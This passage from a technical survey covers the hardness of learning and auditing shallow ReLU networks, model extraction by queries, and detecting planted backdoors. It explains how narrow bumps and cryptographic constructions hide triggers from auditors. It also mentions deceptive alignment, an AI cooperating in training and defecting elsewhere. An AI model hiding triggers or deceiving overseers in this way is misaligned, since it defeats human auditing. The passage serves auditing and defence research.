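n(t) = ReLU(t + R) − ReLU(t − R) + 2 × the sum over j from 1 to 2R of [ReLU(t + R + ¼ − j) − ReLU(t + R + ¾ − j)].

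The first unit starts the wave with slope 1 at t = −R. A quarter of a period later, a unit with output weight −2 changes the slope to −1, and half a period after that, a unit with output weight 2 changes it back to 1. This continues until t = R, where the second unit makes the slope zero. The network outputs 0 outside [−R, R].

With R = 1 there are six units:

n(t) = ReLU(t + 1) − ReLU(t − 1) + 2 ReLU(t + ¼) − 2 ReLU(t + ¾) + 2 ReLU(t − ¾) − 2 ReLU(t − ¼).

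At t = 0.4 this is 1.4 − 0 + 1.3 − 2.3 + 0 − 0.3 = 0.1, which matches the wave's value, ½ − 0.4. Replacing t by γ(w·x) gives a one-hidden-layer network with d inputs and 4R + 2 hidden units. All the units have the same weight list, γw, and differ only in their biases and output weights, so anyone who has the weights can read the secret direction from a single unit.

For d = 100, the smallest frequency the theorem uses is γ = 2√100 = 20. Since w·x has a standard normal distribution, γ(w·x) has standard deviation 20. A range of R = 80 covers four standard deviations on each side and takes 4·80 + 2 = 322 hidden units. For about 6 inputs in 100,000, γ(w·x) falls outside this range, and the network outputs 0 instead of following the wave.

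That is too many for a learner that uses 10,000 examples, since the chance that at least one falls outside is nearly one half. A wider range solves this problem at little cost:

| Range R | Hidden units | Inputs outside the range |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 322 | About 6 in 100,000 |
| 120 | 482 | About 2 in a billion |
| 160 | 642 | About 1 in 10¹⁵ |

The theorem requires R/γ to grow faster than √(log d), so that the fraction outside shrinks faster than any inverse power of d. With γ = 2√d, this requirement gives the condition on the width.

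These numbers only illustrate the construction. The theorem describes how the difficulty grows with d, and it does not imply that a network with 100 inputs and 322 hidden units would resist a determined attack on real hardware. Cryptographers choose key sizes by estimating how much computation the best known attacks need, and Li and colleagues do not make such an estimate.

### Turning a learner into a distinguisher

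Suppose that a polynomial-time algorithm can weakly learn these networks. Someone who has a list of pairs (x, z) and wants to know whether they are CLWE examples or random can then proceed as follows:

1. Apply the triangle wave to every z and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ.
2. Give some of the resulting examples to the learner, which returns a predictor.
3. Measure the predictor's average squared error on the remaining examples.
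4. Generate artificial examples whose remainders really are random, treat them in the same way, and measure the predictor's error on them.
5. Answer "CLWE" if the first error is smaller than the second by a fixed margin, and "random" otherwise.

If the original remainders were random, steps 3 and 4 estimate the same quantity, so the two errors differ only by sampling error. If the remainders came from CLWE, the learner received almost exactly the data it was designed for, and its predictor beats the best constant guess. No predictor can do that on the artificial examples, because their labels are unrelated to the inputs.

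For the triangle wave, the best constant guess is 0, and its average squared error is 1/48, or about 0.0208. Noise with σ = 0.01 adds 0.0001, bringing the error to about 0.0209. A weak learner that improves on this by 0.001 in the CLWE case has an error of about 0.0199 there and at least 0.0209 in the random case. If the predictor's guesses stay close to 0, about 10,000 held-out examples and as many artificial ones make this gap roughly four times the typical sampling error. In general, the number of examples needed is polynomial in d.

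This hardness is average-case, whereas the NP-hardness of verification concerns only the worst networks. The secret direction in CLWE is random, so even a learner that succeeded for one direction in a hundred would break the assumption. A lender that wanted an unlearnable network could draw w at random and build the wave around it, without searching for a hard one.

The lender could also add a multiple of this wave to an ordinary scoring network. An auditor with only the log might learn the ordinary part well, but no fast method could tell whether the remaining variation was noise or followed a fixed rule that sorted applicants along a secret direction.

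### Why gradient descent was already known to fail

Before this theorem, theorists already had evidence against the most common methods for training networks. The evidence concerns learners that, like those in Tiegel's lower bound, receive only approximate averages over the distribution. A request for such an average is called a statistical query. A correlational query is restricted to averages of the label multiplied by some function of the input.

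Gradient descent on the average squared error needs only correlational queries. To adjust a weight θ in a predictor h, it computes the average of (h(x) − y) times the derivative of h with respect to θ. The part that contains h(x) doesn't involve the labels, so a learner that knows the input distribution can compute it without a query. The rest is the average of y times a function of x, which is a correlational query.

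The network with γ = 20 shows why such averages may not help. The correlation between the predicted wave and the true wave is about 0.09 when the guess at w is one degree off, and below one billionth when it is three degrees off. A learner whose guess is ten degrees off therefore gets no usable sign that nine degrees would be better. Guessing at random doesn't work either, because in 100 dimensions fewer than one direction in 10¹²⁰ lies within three degrees of w or its opposite.

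This observation gives a lower bound that needs no cryptographic assumption. In 100 dimensions, one can choose more than 10¹⁰⁰ directions that are all at least three degrees from each other and from each other's opposites. Their waves are almost uncorrelated, so no function of the input can have a correlation above 0.001 with more than about a million of them. If the answers are accurate only to within 0.001, "zero" is an acceptable answer for all the other directions. Each query therefore eliminates at most about a million candidates, so the learner would need more than 10⁹⁰ queries.

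In 2020 Surbhi Goel and co-authors, and separately Diakonikolas, Kane, Kontonis and Zarifis, proved bounds of this type for other one-hidden-layer networks with Gaussian inputs. Their bounds hold without label noise and for widths that grow with d, however slowly, but they do not cover every fast algorithm. Chen and colleagues give the example of Hermite polynomials, which are uncorrelated with one another under Gaussian inputs. There are so many of these polynomials that a learner limited to correlational queries needs a very large number of queries, while one that can use averages of arbitrary functions of input and label needs far fewer.

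Chen and colleagues also describe a result by Vempala and Wilmes that limits what can be proved about these more general queries. If any two different functions in a class almost never give the same output, a learner needs only polynomially many general queries when the labels contain no noise. The triangle waves have this property within their range. The bounds also need not apply to gradient descent if it processes one example at a time instead of using averages. A specially designed network trained this way can, in principle, carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm. Theorists therefore had to use cryptography to rule out all fast learners.

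### How much noise the hardness needs

Song, Zadik and Bruna used most of this approach three years before Li and colleagues, in *On the Cryptographic Hardness of Learning Single Periodic Neurons* (2021). They apply a cosine to CLWE remainders and show that learning cos(2πγ w·x) is hard when an adversary may change each label by a small amount. A one-hidden-layer ReLU network can approximate a cosine closely, and the approximation error can be treated as part of the adversary's changes, so the result extends to ReLU networks.

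The weakness of this result is that it lets an adversary choose the errors, so the difficulty might disappear with ordinary noise. Song and colleagues partly addressed this concern by pointing out that their proof needs only one particular kind of random error, which depends on the input. Li and colleagues resolved it fully by masking that error with Gaussian noise and replacing the approximation with an exact network.

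Song and colleagues also show that the examples contain enough information to learn the cosine. An exponential-time algorithm can learn it from only slightly more than d examples, even if the adversary can change the labels by a small constant amount. The algorithm tries a fine grid of directions and keeps one that fits.

If the labels can be arbitrary, even a single hidden unit is hard to fit. Diakonikolas, Kane and Ren (2023), in *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces and ReLU Regression*, use labels that alternate between 1 and −1 in bands along a secret direction. No ReLU fits these labels well, but some ReLU fits them slightly better than a constant. If LWE requires nearly exponential time, then for sufficiently small ε, finding a predictor whose error is within ε of the best ReLU's takes time at least d raised to a power of 1/ε. But without noise, a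 polynomial-time algorithm can learn a single ReLU from Gaussian inputs.

| Result | Hidden layers | Noise in the labels | Learners it rules out | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel and co-authors, and Diakonikolas and co-authors, 2020 | One | None | Those using correlational queries | None |
| Song and colleagues, 2021 | One | Small, chosen by an adversary | All polynomial-time learners | GapSVP is hard for quantum algorithms |
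| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Two | None | Those using any statistical queries | None |
| Chen and colleagues, 2022 | Two | None | All polynomial-time learners | Learning with Rounding is hard |
| Li and colleagues, 2024 | One | Small and Gaussian | All polynomial-time learners | GapSVP is hard for quantum algorithms |

The two results by Chen and colleagues need no noise but use a second hidden layer. Their proofs start from functions of bits that are hard to learn, such as the rounding functions in the previous section, and treat the sign of each Gaussian input as a bit. A ReLU network's output is continuous, so the network cannot compute a sign exactly and instead approximates it with a steep ramp around zero. The ramp gives a wrong value when an input is very close to zero, so the network also contains units that detect such inputs and push its output to zero.

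Anyone with examples of the original function can produce examples for this network by giving each bit a random Gaussian magnitude and correcting the label if any magnitude is too small. The construction also avoids the obstacle found by Vempala and Wilmes, because any two such networks both output exactly zero on a noticeable fraction of inputs. The construction needs one layer to turn the inputs into bits and another to compute the function, and nobody has found a way to do both in one layer.

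*Information Loss Is All You Need* (2026) also proves that two-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn even from noise-free examples, but it uses a different assumption, that worst-case lattice problems are hard for quantum algorithms. Its inputs are uniform on a finite grid instead of Gaussian.

### Learning without noise

The proof by Li and colleagues fails when the network has one hidden layer and there is no noise, and a known algorithm shows that it must. The algorithm uses the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) method from 1982, which finds fairly short vectors in a lattice in polynomial time.

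An example with one input x and one unknown weight s illustrates the idea. Suppose the log shows only the remainder of s·x modulo 1, which is 0.3 when x = 1 and 0.25269 when x = √2. Then s = K₁ + 0.3 and √2·s = K₂ + 0.25269 for some whole numbers K₁ and K₂. Eliminating s gives K₂ − √2·K₁ = 0.17157. The small whole numbers that satisfy this are K₁ = 2 and K₂ = 3, so s = 2.3. But if the second remainder could be off by 0.03, K₁ = 14 and K₂ = 20 would also fit, and s might be 14.3.

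Any d + 1 examples with d inputs each satisfy a linear relation. Song and colleagues use this relation to eliminate the secret direction w, which leaves one equation. Its unknowns are the missing whole numbers and the signs, which are lost because a cosine is the same for t and −t. Trying all combinations would take exponential time, but LLL finds the right one in polynomial time. Solving a system of linear equations then gives w. Bruna and colleagues had already used LLL to solve CLWE without noise, but needed about d² examples.

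This method also learns the networks from the hardness proof when there is no noise. If a label y is on the triangle wave, then 1 − 2 sin²(2πy) equals cos(4πγ w·x), a cosine with twice the frequency. For the network with 100 inputs, an auditor with exact outputs could convert 101 labels this way and apply Song and colleagues' algorithm, provided that no input fell outside the wave's range.

The labels do have to be extremely precise. The guarantee by Song and colleagues covers errors up to exp(−(d log d)³). For d = 100, this means about 42 million correct decimal places, compared with about 16 in a double-precision number.

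Rounding the outputs is enough to make the problem hard again. Suppose the network adds no noise, but the log rounds its outputs to a grid whose spacing is a fixed inverse power of d. If we take CLWE examples with a much smaller error, apply the wave and round the result, we almost always get the network's rounded output, except when the true output is very close to the boundary between two rounded values. A learner that worked on rounded logs would therefore solve CLWE too, so the absence of deliberate noise doesn't guarantee that an auditor can learn the network efficiently.

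Under a stronger assumption, Li and colleagues extend their theorem to noise that shrinks faster than any inverse power of d. For example, if no polynomial-time quantum algorithm solves GapSVP to within a factor of 2^(√n) in dimension n, learning is hard even when the noise is only about 2^(−d^(1/3)). More generally, they show that a fast learner for any noise variance down to 2^(−o(√d)) would yield a major advance on LLL, whose approximation factor for GapSVP is exponential in the dimension.

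The theorem leaves open whether some other one-hidden-layer networks are hard to learn from exact outputs. Diakonikolas and Kane (2024) called the complexity of learning networks without biases in this setting an open problem, and progress since then has been on easier subclasses.

### Networks with only positive output weights

The triangle-wave network needs both positive and negative output weights. If every output weight is positive, each unit can only increase the slope as one moves along a line, so the output cannot fall once it has started to rise, and therefore cannot oscillate.

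*Learning Positive Linear Combinations of ReLUs in Fully Polynomial Time* (Diakonikolas, Diakonikolas and colleagues, October 2026) gives the first algorithm that learns all such networks without biases from Gaussian inputs in time polynomial in d, k and 1/ε. Earlier algorithms took longer than polynomial time in k or 1/ε, or assumed that the hidden units' weight lists were sufficiently different from one another. The new algorithm also tolerates independent noise in the labels.

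Since ReLU(z) = z/2 + |z|/2, every such network is a linear function plus a sum of absolute values |wⱼ·x| with positive coefficients. The algorithm first finds the linear function by averaging the label times the input, and subtracts it. To find the directions wⱼ, it then picks a random direction u and computes an average in which each wⱼ has weight proportional to a high power of |wⱼ·u|.

The high power magnifies small differences in inner product. If one hidden direction has an inner product of 0.2 with the probe and another has 0.1, the tenth power gives the first 1,024 times as much weight, so the average points roughly along the first direction. Because the coefficients are all positive, the contributions of different units cannot cancel. With mixed signs, a group of units could contribute nothing to such averages even though it affected the output.

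The algorithm repeats this with many probes to build a list that contains a rough estimate of every important direction, along with many useless ones. It then improves the estimates in rounds. In each round it generates corrections, tests which candidates are close to a hidden direction, and removes duplicates, so that at most k candidates remain. Finally, it fits the coefficients by linear regression.

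The resulting predictor is a linear formula plus at most k absolute values, so the auditor can write it as a small one-hidden-layer network and inspect it. The guarantee still covers only average error on Gaussian inputs, so the predictor may differ greatly from the real network on rare inputs. Zheng (2026), in *Polynomial Learning of Positive ReLU Networks under Gaussian Inputs*, announced essentially the same result at about the same time, though Diakonikolas and colleagues write that the paper leaves out most proof details.

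For networks with no biases and output weights of mixed signs, the fastest general method that Diakonikolas and colleagues report takes time (dk/ε)^(O(k)). This is polynomial for any fixed number of hidden units k, but the exponent grows with k. When they wrote, it was still unknown whether a fully polynomial algorithm exists for such networks. Their method cannot be applied directly because it needs only correlational queries, and the lower bounds from 2020 rule out all such methods when the output weights can have either sign.

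## Recovering the network when samples are not the only access

The lattice-based theorems apply to an auditor who has only examples. Other kinds of access can make the same networks easy to audit, and the triangle-wave network from Li and colleagues' proof is a good test case. The version with 100 inputs and 322 hidden units computes one weighted sum, t = 20(w·x), and applies a triangle wave to it. The wave repeats 160 times between t = −80 and t = 80 and is zero outside that range. The direction w, a list of 100 numbers, is secret.

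### One network, three kinds of access

Learning these networks from noisy random examples is as hard as solving lattice problems, but an auditor who can choose the inputs can find w with 101 queries. One query sets every input to zero, which gives an output of 0. Each of the other 100 sets one input to 0.01 and the rest to zero. This moves t by at most 0.2, so t stays on the wave's rising piece around zero, which ends at ¼, and the output is exactly 0.2 times the corresponding entry of w. Taking the same differences around almost any other point within the wave's range gives the same direction or its opposite, so the auditor can guess that the output depends on a single weighted sum and trace the wave along a line in direction w. Queries spaced 0.1 apart in t put at least two points on every linear piece, so about 1,600 more queries recover the whole wave.

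The hardness theorem allows noise in the outputs, so a fair comparison should allow it here too. Suppose every answer has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.01. For each of the 100 input coordinates, the auditor can query the network at 0.01 and −0.01 and average 10,000 answers at each point. This takes two million queries and estimates w to within about 0.2 degrees. The wave predicted from that estimate has a correlation of about 0.9 with the true one, and queries farther from zero can then refine the estimate.

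All the hidden units share w, so an auditor with the weights can read it from any of them. The shared w also makes verification easy, because all the switching surfaces are parallel and the network has only 323 linear pieces. Without a shared w, 322 hidden units can cut a 100-dimensional space into more than 10⁸⁵ regions. To find the maximum over a box of inputs, the auditor computes the lowest and highest t that the box allows, then evaluates the wave at those two values and at every kink between them, which is at most 324 evaluations.

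For example, suppose every entry of w is 0.1, and the box allows each input to move by up to 0.001 from a point where t = 2.8. Then t lies between 2.6 and 3. The wave is −0.1 at 2.6, falls to −0.25 at the kink at 2.75, and rises to 0 at 3, so the maximum in the box is 0.

The hardness of learning therefore limits what someone can work out from a log of examples, but it does not by itself imply that auditing is hard for someone who holds the weights. A network that no fast algorithm can learn from examples may still be among the easiest to verify.

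### Reading off hidden units from queries

Most networks have hidden units that point in many directions, so differences around one point are not enough. A learner with query access can instead look for the points where units turn on or off. Along any straight line through the input space, the output of a one-hidden-layer network consists of connected straight segments, and its slope changes only at those points.

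The maximum network from the first section, ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂) − ReLU(−x₂), illustrates this. With x₂ fixed at 1, the output stays at 1 until x₁ reaches 1, then rises with slope 1. Small changes to x₁ and x₂ give slopes of (0, 1) just before this kink and (1, 0) just after it. Units that do not switch at the kink contribute the same slopes on both sides, so the difference, (1, −1), comes from the unit that does switch. The kink is at (1, 1), where x₁ − x₂ = 0, so this unit has no bias.

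The learner cannot tell from a kink which side of it the hidden unit is active on. ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) bend by the same amount in the same place and differ only by the linear function x₁ − x₂, so the learner can choose either and correct the difference with a linear term. For example, x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and x₁ + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) both equal the maximum network everywhere. The learner also cannot tell from either formula that the original network had three hidden units, because the two units that are missing from the formula together compute a linear function.

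Daniely and Granot (2021), in *An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network*, recovered one-hidden-layer networks of any width by querying them at chosen inputs. Earlier methods had to find the sign of every unit, either by limiting the width or by trying all combinations. The new algorithm searches along a line for one kink after another, measures the slopes on both sides of each, and then fits the linear term. It does not need to be given the width, and the network it returns agrees with the original on every input.

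The number of queries is proportional to kd + k log(1/δ) for k hidden units and d inputs. The first term is about the number of weights. The parameter δ measures how well separated the kinks are. Along the search lines, every linear piece must be at least δ long, all kinks must lie within 1/δ of the origin, and no two pieces may follow the same linear formula. Daniely and Granot show that adding a tiny random number to every weight almost certainly produces a network that meets these conditions with a δ large enough for polynomial time. They also recover many networks with two hidden layers (their title counts the output as a third) if the first layer has no more units than there are inputs.

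Someone who builds a network by hand can violate these conditions. Chen, Klivans and Meka (2021), in *Efficiently Learning Any One Hidden Layer ReLU Network From Queries*, give the example of a narrow bump made from three units:

F(x) = ReLU(x − a) + ReLU(x − a − δ) − ReLU(2x − 2a − δ).

With a = 3 and δ = 0.01, this function is zero up to 3, rises to 0.005, and returns to zero at 3.01. A binary search between −10 and 10 compares the slopes at the ends and in the middle, finds that all three are zero, and stops without finding the bump. To be sure of finding it, a learner must space queries at most 0.01 apart, which takes about 2,000 queries.

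The 2021 algorithm by Chen and colleagues handles such networks by approximating them rather than recovering them exactly. It cuts a random line into short intervals of equal length, estimates the slopes at each midpoint, and takes the differences between these estimates. Some of these differences closely approximate hidden units, and linear regression then finds a combination that fits the output. Units too close together to separate do not prevent a good approximation, because a much smaller network can approximate the whole cluster.

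The algorithm works for every original network, including those with biases and output weights of either sign, and returns a one-hidden-layer network whose average squared error on Gaussian inputs is at most ε. Its running time and number of queries are polynomial in d, k, 1/ε and bounds on the size of the weights and biases. The dependence on the size of the weights is unavoidable. If δ is a millionth and the builder multiplies the bump by a billion, the bump is 500 high and contributes noticeably to the average error. Finding it between −10 and 10 still takes about 20 million queries.

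In their 2022 paper on networks with two hidden layers, Chen and colleagues also proved that, from some fixed number of hidden layers onwards, no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every ReLU network even from queries, assuming that either LWE or a standard problem from number-theoretic cryptography is hard. They left open what that number is.

### Extraction in practice

Security researchers call this recovery model extraction and usually study it as theft, but an auditor can use the same methods. Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov (2020), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*, treated a network like a cipher that an attacker can test with chosen messages. Their largest example had 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a small handwritten-digit image, and a single hidden layer of 128 units. They recovered it in under an hour with about three million queries, or 30 for each of its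 roughly 100,000 weights. Over all inputs between 0 and 1, the copy's output differed from the original's by at most about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The best earlier method used 1.2 million queries on this network, and its copy's output could be off by 34.

After finding a kink by binary search, the attack steps a small distance in both directions along each input, adds the two outputs, and subtracts twice the output at the kink, which cancels everything linear. On the maximum network at (1, 1), a step of 0.01 along x₁ gives 1.01 + 1 − 2 = 0.01, and a step along x₂ gives the same, so the two weights of the unit that switches at the kink are equal in size. Stepping along both inputs together gives 1.01 + 0.99 − 2 = 0, so the weights have opposite signs.

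The steps must be small enough that no other unit switches, so the outputs must be precise. If a step of one millionth changes the output by one millionth, a service that reports four decimal places will show no change. Carlini and colleagues assumed full 64-bit outputs, but their first estimate of the weights was still accurate only to about one part in a million, and they needed a further procedure to refine it. In deeper networks this error grows with each layer, reaching about one part in 10,000 at the second, which can make the third impossible to recover without the refinement.

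They also assumed that the attacker can submit any input and knows the number and width of the layers, and that the network uses only ReLU units. They considered only the ReLU assumption fundamental, because their attack depends on the kinks that ReLUs create. Researchers have since relaxed several of these assumptions. *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026), a paper on convolutional networks, cites attacks that work when the service returns only a label, and an attack on networks with non-linear activations that Asselineau and colleagues presented at CRYPTO in August 2026.

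Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption*, removed the need to know the network's architecture in advance. Their attack guesses that a hidden layer has one unit, then two, and so on, and begins to recover the next layer under each guess. If the guess is too large by three, for example, the weight lists recovered for the next layer end in exactly three zeros. Shen and colleagues carried out complete attacks on a range of deep networks. They believe nobody had done this before without knowing the architecture, though they credit Daniely and Granot with solving the case of one hidden layer.

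The networks in these experiments were not designed to resist extraction, but an auditor may face a provider who wants to prevent it. Extraction queries are easy to recognise because they come in clusters of nearly identical inputs, so a provider could answer them from a different network. Providers can also limit the number of queries or add noise to the answers. Chen and colleagues (2021) suggest that the right kind of noise might make extraction provably hard. An auditor who plans to rely on queries should therefore settle the number of queries and the precision of the answers in advance, and check the recovered network against ordinary inputs from the provider's log.

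### When random examples are enough

Without queries, an auditor can still learn some networks from Gaussian examples, such as those with very few hidden units and no biases. The output of such a network with k hidden units depends only on k weighted sums of the input, and so only on the input's projection onto the k-dimensional space spanned by the units' weight vectors. If a learner can find this space, it can search there by brute force for a good approximation to the network, even if the input has thousands of coordinates.

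To find the space, the learner averages the label multiplied by products of inputs. Products of two inputs would suffice if units never cancelled, but they can. For instance, the function

f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − |x₁ + x₂|/√2 − |x₁ − x₂|/√2

takes eight ReLU units, two for each absolute value. Its average over Gaussian inputs is zero, and so is the average of f(x) times any product of up to three inputs. Products of four inputs are the first to reveal it. With more directions, evenly spaced and with alternating signs, k units can hide from all products of fewer than k/2 inputs. Given 100 inputs, there are about 4.4 million different products of four and about 4 × 10¹³ of ten, which is what a 20-unit network of this type requires.

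This is why the exponent in the running time grows with k. *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* (2023) gave the first algorithm that is polynomial in d and 1/ε for every fixed k, but its exponent grows faster than any power of k. Within months, *A faster and simpler algorithm for learning shallow networks* (Chen and Narayanan, 2023) reduced the running time to (dk/ε)^(O(k²)), and *Efficiently Learning One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks via Schur Polynomials* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2023) reduced it to (dk/ε)^(O(k)). If we ignore the constants hidden in the exponents, a network with three units and 100 inputs at ε = 0.1 would take about 2 × 10³¹ steps with an exponent of k² and about 3 × 10¹⁰ with an exponent of k. Both of these later algorithms are restricted to correlational queries, and the lower bounds from 2020 show that such learners cannot do much better than an exponent proportional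 to k.

The slower algorithm, by Chen and Narayanan, has an advantage for auditing. It returns a linear function plus at most k absolute values, which is a small one-hidden-layer network that an auditor can inspect and pass to a verifier. The algorithm by Diakonikolas and Kane returns a more complicated predictor that is not a ReLU network. They believe they could adapt their method to return a sum of slightly smoothed ReLUs, but the exponent would then also grow like k².

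Neither algorithm is guaranteed to find the original weights, and in general no algorithm can be. For example, ReLU(u·x) + ReLU(v·x) − ReLU((u + v)·x) is zero unless u·x and v·x have opposite signs. This happens for one Gaussian input in 180 if u and v are one degree apart, and for one in 180 million if they are a millionth of a degree apart. In the second case, a log of ordinary length would contain no input on which these three units affect the output.

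*Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) gives an algorithm suited to cases where the number of inputs, d, is the main obstacle. The algorithm also returns a ReLU network. The number of examples it needs is proportional to d and its running time is proportional to d², but both grow exponentially with the size of the network and 1/ε.

The other favourable case allows many units, with biases, as long as their weight lists are linearly independent, meaning that no list is a combination of the others. Awasthi, Tang and Vijayaraghavan (2021), in *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Depth-2 Neural Networks with General ReLU Activations*, learn such networks in polynomial time. They arrange the averages over products of inputs into a tensor, a table with three or more indices. The tensor is a sum of one simple term per hidden unit. A known algorithm finds this decomposition,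 which is unique for these tensors, whereas a matrix can be written as a sum of simple terms in many ways.

Biases complicate this because a unit can contribute nothing to some of the averages. For example, when the weight lists have length 1, a unit whose bias is 1 or −1 is missing from the fourth-order tensor. Awasthi and colleagues therefore decompose tensors of several orders, so that every unit with a moderate bias appears in at least one of them. A unit with a very large positive bias is almost always on, so it is nearly linear, and a unit with a very large negative bias is almost never on. The algorithm approximates the combined effect of these units with a linear function instead of recovering each one.

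The running time also depends on how close the weight vectors are to being linearly dependent. It is polynomial in the inverse of the smallest singular value of the matrix they form. For two unit vectors, this inverse is 1 if they are perpendicular and about 81 if they are one degree apart, and it grows without limit as they become parallel.

| Condition on the network | Learner | Running time | Does the triangle-wave network meet it? |
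|---|---|---|---|
| Few units, no biases | Chen and Narayanan | (dk/ε)^(O(k²)) | No: it has 322 units, all with biases |
| Few units, no biases | Diakonikolas and Kane | (dk/ε)^(O(k)) | No, for the same reason |
| Linearly independent weight lists | Awasthi and colleagues | Polynomial, including in the inverse of the smallest singular value | No: all the weight lists are equal |
| Positive output weights, no biases | Diakonikolas and colleagues | Polynomial | No: 161 output weights are negative |

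The triangle-wave network's hardness depends on its units being parallel and having biases. Without biases, the 322 parallel units would reduce to a function with a single kink. If the units had biases but were not parallel, the weights would in principle be recoverable, because Awasthi and colleagues prove that a network's outputs determine its parameters, up to the signs of the units, when no two weight lists are parallel and no output weight is zero.

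The algorithm also extends to networks with more units than inputs, provided that every weight has received a small random perturbation. Such a perturbation can make even deliberately constructed networks like the triangle wave recoverable, although recovery takes more work as the perturbation shrinks. The randomness often involved in training does not guarantee well-separated weight lists, and an auditor who has only a log cannot check this condition directly.

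### What a recovered network leaves to do

Recovering a network gives the auditor its weights, but deciding from them whether any input produces a forbidden output is NP-hard in general. The networks built from 3-SAT formulas show that even a complete recovery may not help. For a formula with 100 variables, the output at a corner of the unit cube is 50 minus the number of clauses that the corner violates. Each clause involves only three inputs, so the outputs at the corners with at most three 1s determine the outputs at all the others. There are 166,751 such corners, and a few million random corners would serve as well. After querying either set, the auditor can predict the output at any of the 10³⁰ corners, but deciding whether any of those outputs reaches 50 still means deciding whether the formula can be satisfied. The triangle-wave network, by contrast, is hard to learn from examples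 but easy to verify.

A successful verification of the copy applies to the original only if the auditor allows for the difference between their outputs. If the outputs never differ by more than 4 × 10⁻⁸ in the region, the auditor need only show that the copy stays below the threshold by that margin. Exact methods and high-precision extraction can justify such a margin when their assumptions hold.

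A guarantee about average error does not limit how wrong the copy can be on rare inputs. If the average squared error is one millionth, the copy can still be wrong by more than 0.1 on up to one typical input in 10,000. The extra unit 50 ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 20) from the first section is an extreme case. A copy that leaves it out has an average squared error below 10⁻⁴³ on Gaussian inputs, so it satisfies any average-error guarantee that an auditor could reasonably ask for.

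An exact method could still find that unit if the auditor searches far enough from the origin, because the unit's switching surface crosses almost every line. Someone who wanted to avoid detection could instead use a narrow bump, which leaves the network unchanged on both sides. The auditor needs more queries to find the bump as it gets narrower.

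## Testing for a planted trigger

An auditor who has the weights can see every unit in a narrow bump, but the weights alone do not show whether somebody put the bump there on purpose. Verification does not answer this question, because it needs a rule about which outputs are forbidden. Suppose a bank buys a network that approves or refuses loans, and the seller can get any application approved by changing a few digits of the requested amount. Approval is an acceptable output, so no list of forbidden outputs would expose the seller. An ordinary training error can also make a network fail verification, so a failure does not prove that somebody planted a trigger. The auditor has to decide whether the network differs from one that honest training would have produced.

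One way to restore a rule is to define a trigger as a fixed pattern that forces a chosen output when stamped on any input. Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, proves that deciding whether a ReLU network has such a trigger, with entries from a finite set of values, is Σ₂ᵖ-complete. This class contains questions of the form "is there a pattern such that, for every input, …?" and is one level above coNP, the class that contains verification. A verifier can check one candidate pattern, but a polynomial number of such checks can't determine whether a trigger exists unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses. Wurm's proof uses networks with two hidden layers. With one hidden layer, the problem is still at least coNP-hard, because it becomes verification when the network ignores the entries that the pattern changes. Whether it is also Σ₂ᵖ-complete remains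 open.

This definition applies regardless of who made the network. A test for deliberate alteration has to compare the network with unaltered ones, and *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (2024) concludes that, under very general assumptions, no detector can work without some knowledge of the attacker's strategy. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that, under cryptographic or average-case assumptions such as the hardness of CLWE, no efficient algorithm can distinguish certain altered networks with one hidden layer of random features from unaltered ones, even given the weights. Wurm points out that this average-case result and the worst-case Σ₂ᵖ result do not imply each other.

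### Judging one input at a time

An auditor who cannot judge the network as a whole may still be able to judge each input when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game between an attacker and a defender. It concerns a class of functions with yes-or-no outputs, such as networks whose output is compared with a threshold:

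1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function f from the class.
2. Chance draws a trigger x* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses an altered function f* from the same class. It must differ from f at x*, but on no more than a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input, or f* with x*. The defender sees the full description of the function, can draw more inputs from the distribution, and must accept or reject.

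The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the altered one. The class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method lets the defender win with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

The trigger has to be random, and the attacker must choose f before seeing it. Otherwise the attacker could swap the roles of the original and altered functions. For example, in the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one n-bit string, an attacker who knew the trigger x* in advance could choose an original that outputs 1 at x* and an altered function that outputs 1 at some other random string. Whether the defender received the original or the altered function, its 1 would be at a random place, and the input that came with it would be random and unrelated. No method could tell the two cases apart better than by guessing, even though the class is very simple.

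This requirement limits what the game can model. Christiano and colleagues are interested in the game partly as an analogy for deceptive alignment, where an AI system behaves cooperatively in training and uncooperatively elsewhere. They acknowledge that the inputs that trigger such behaviour need not be random.

### How rare the alteration must be

If computing time is unlimited, the outcome depends almost entirely on ε and on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in the class can label in every possible way. A single threshold unit with two inputs can label three suitably placed points in all eight ways, but it cannot label any four points in all sixteen ways, so its VC dimension is 3.

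Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension V, the best defender wins with probability between 1 − 15Vε and 1 − (V − 1)ε/2, except that it can always win half the time by guessing. Its probability of winning therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε becomes small compared with 1/V.

The defender relearns the suspect function from its outputs. It draws about 1/(5ε) random inputs, labels them by running the function, and uses only these examples to predict the output at the input being tested. It repeats this with fresh samples and rejects if most predictions disagree with the function's actual output.

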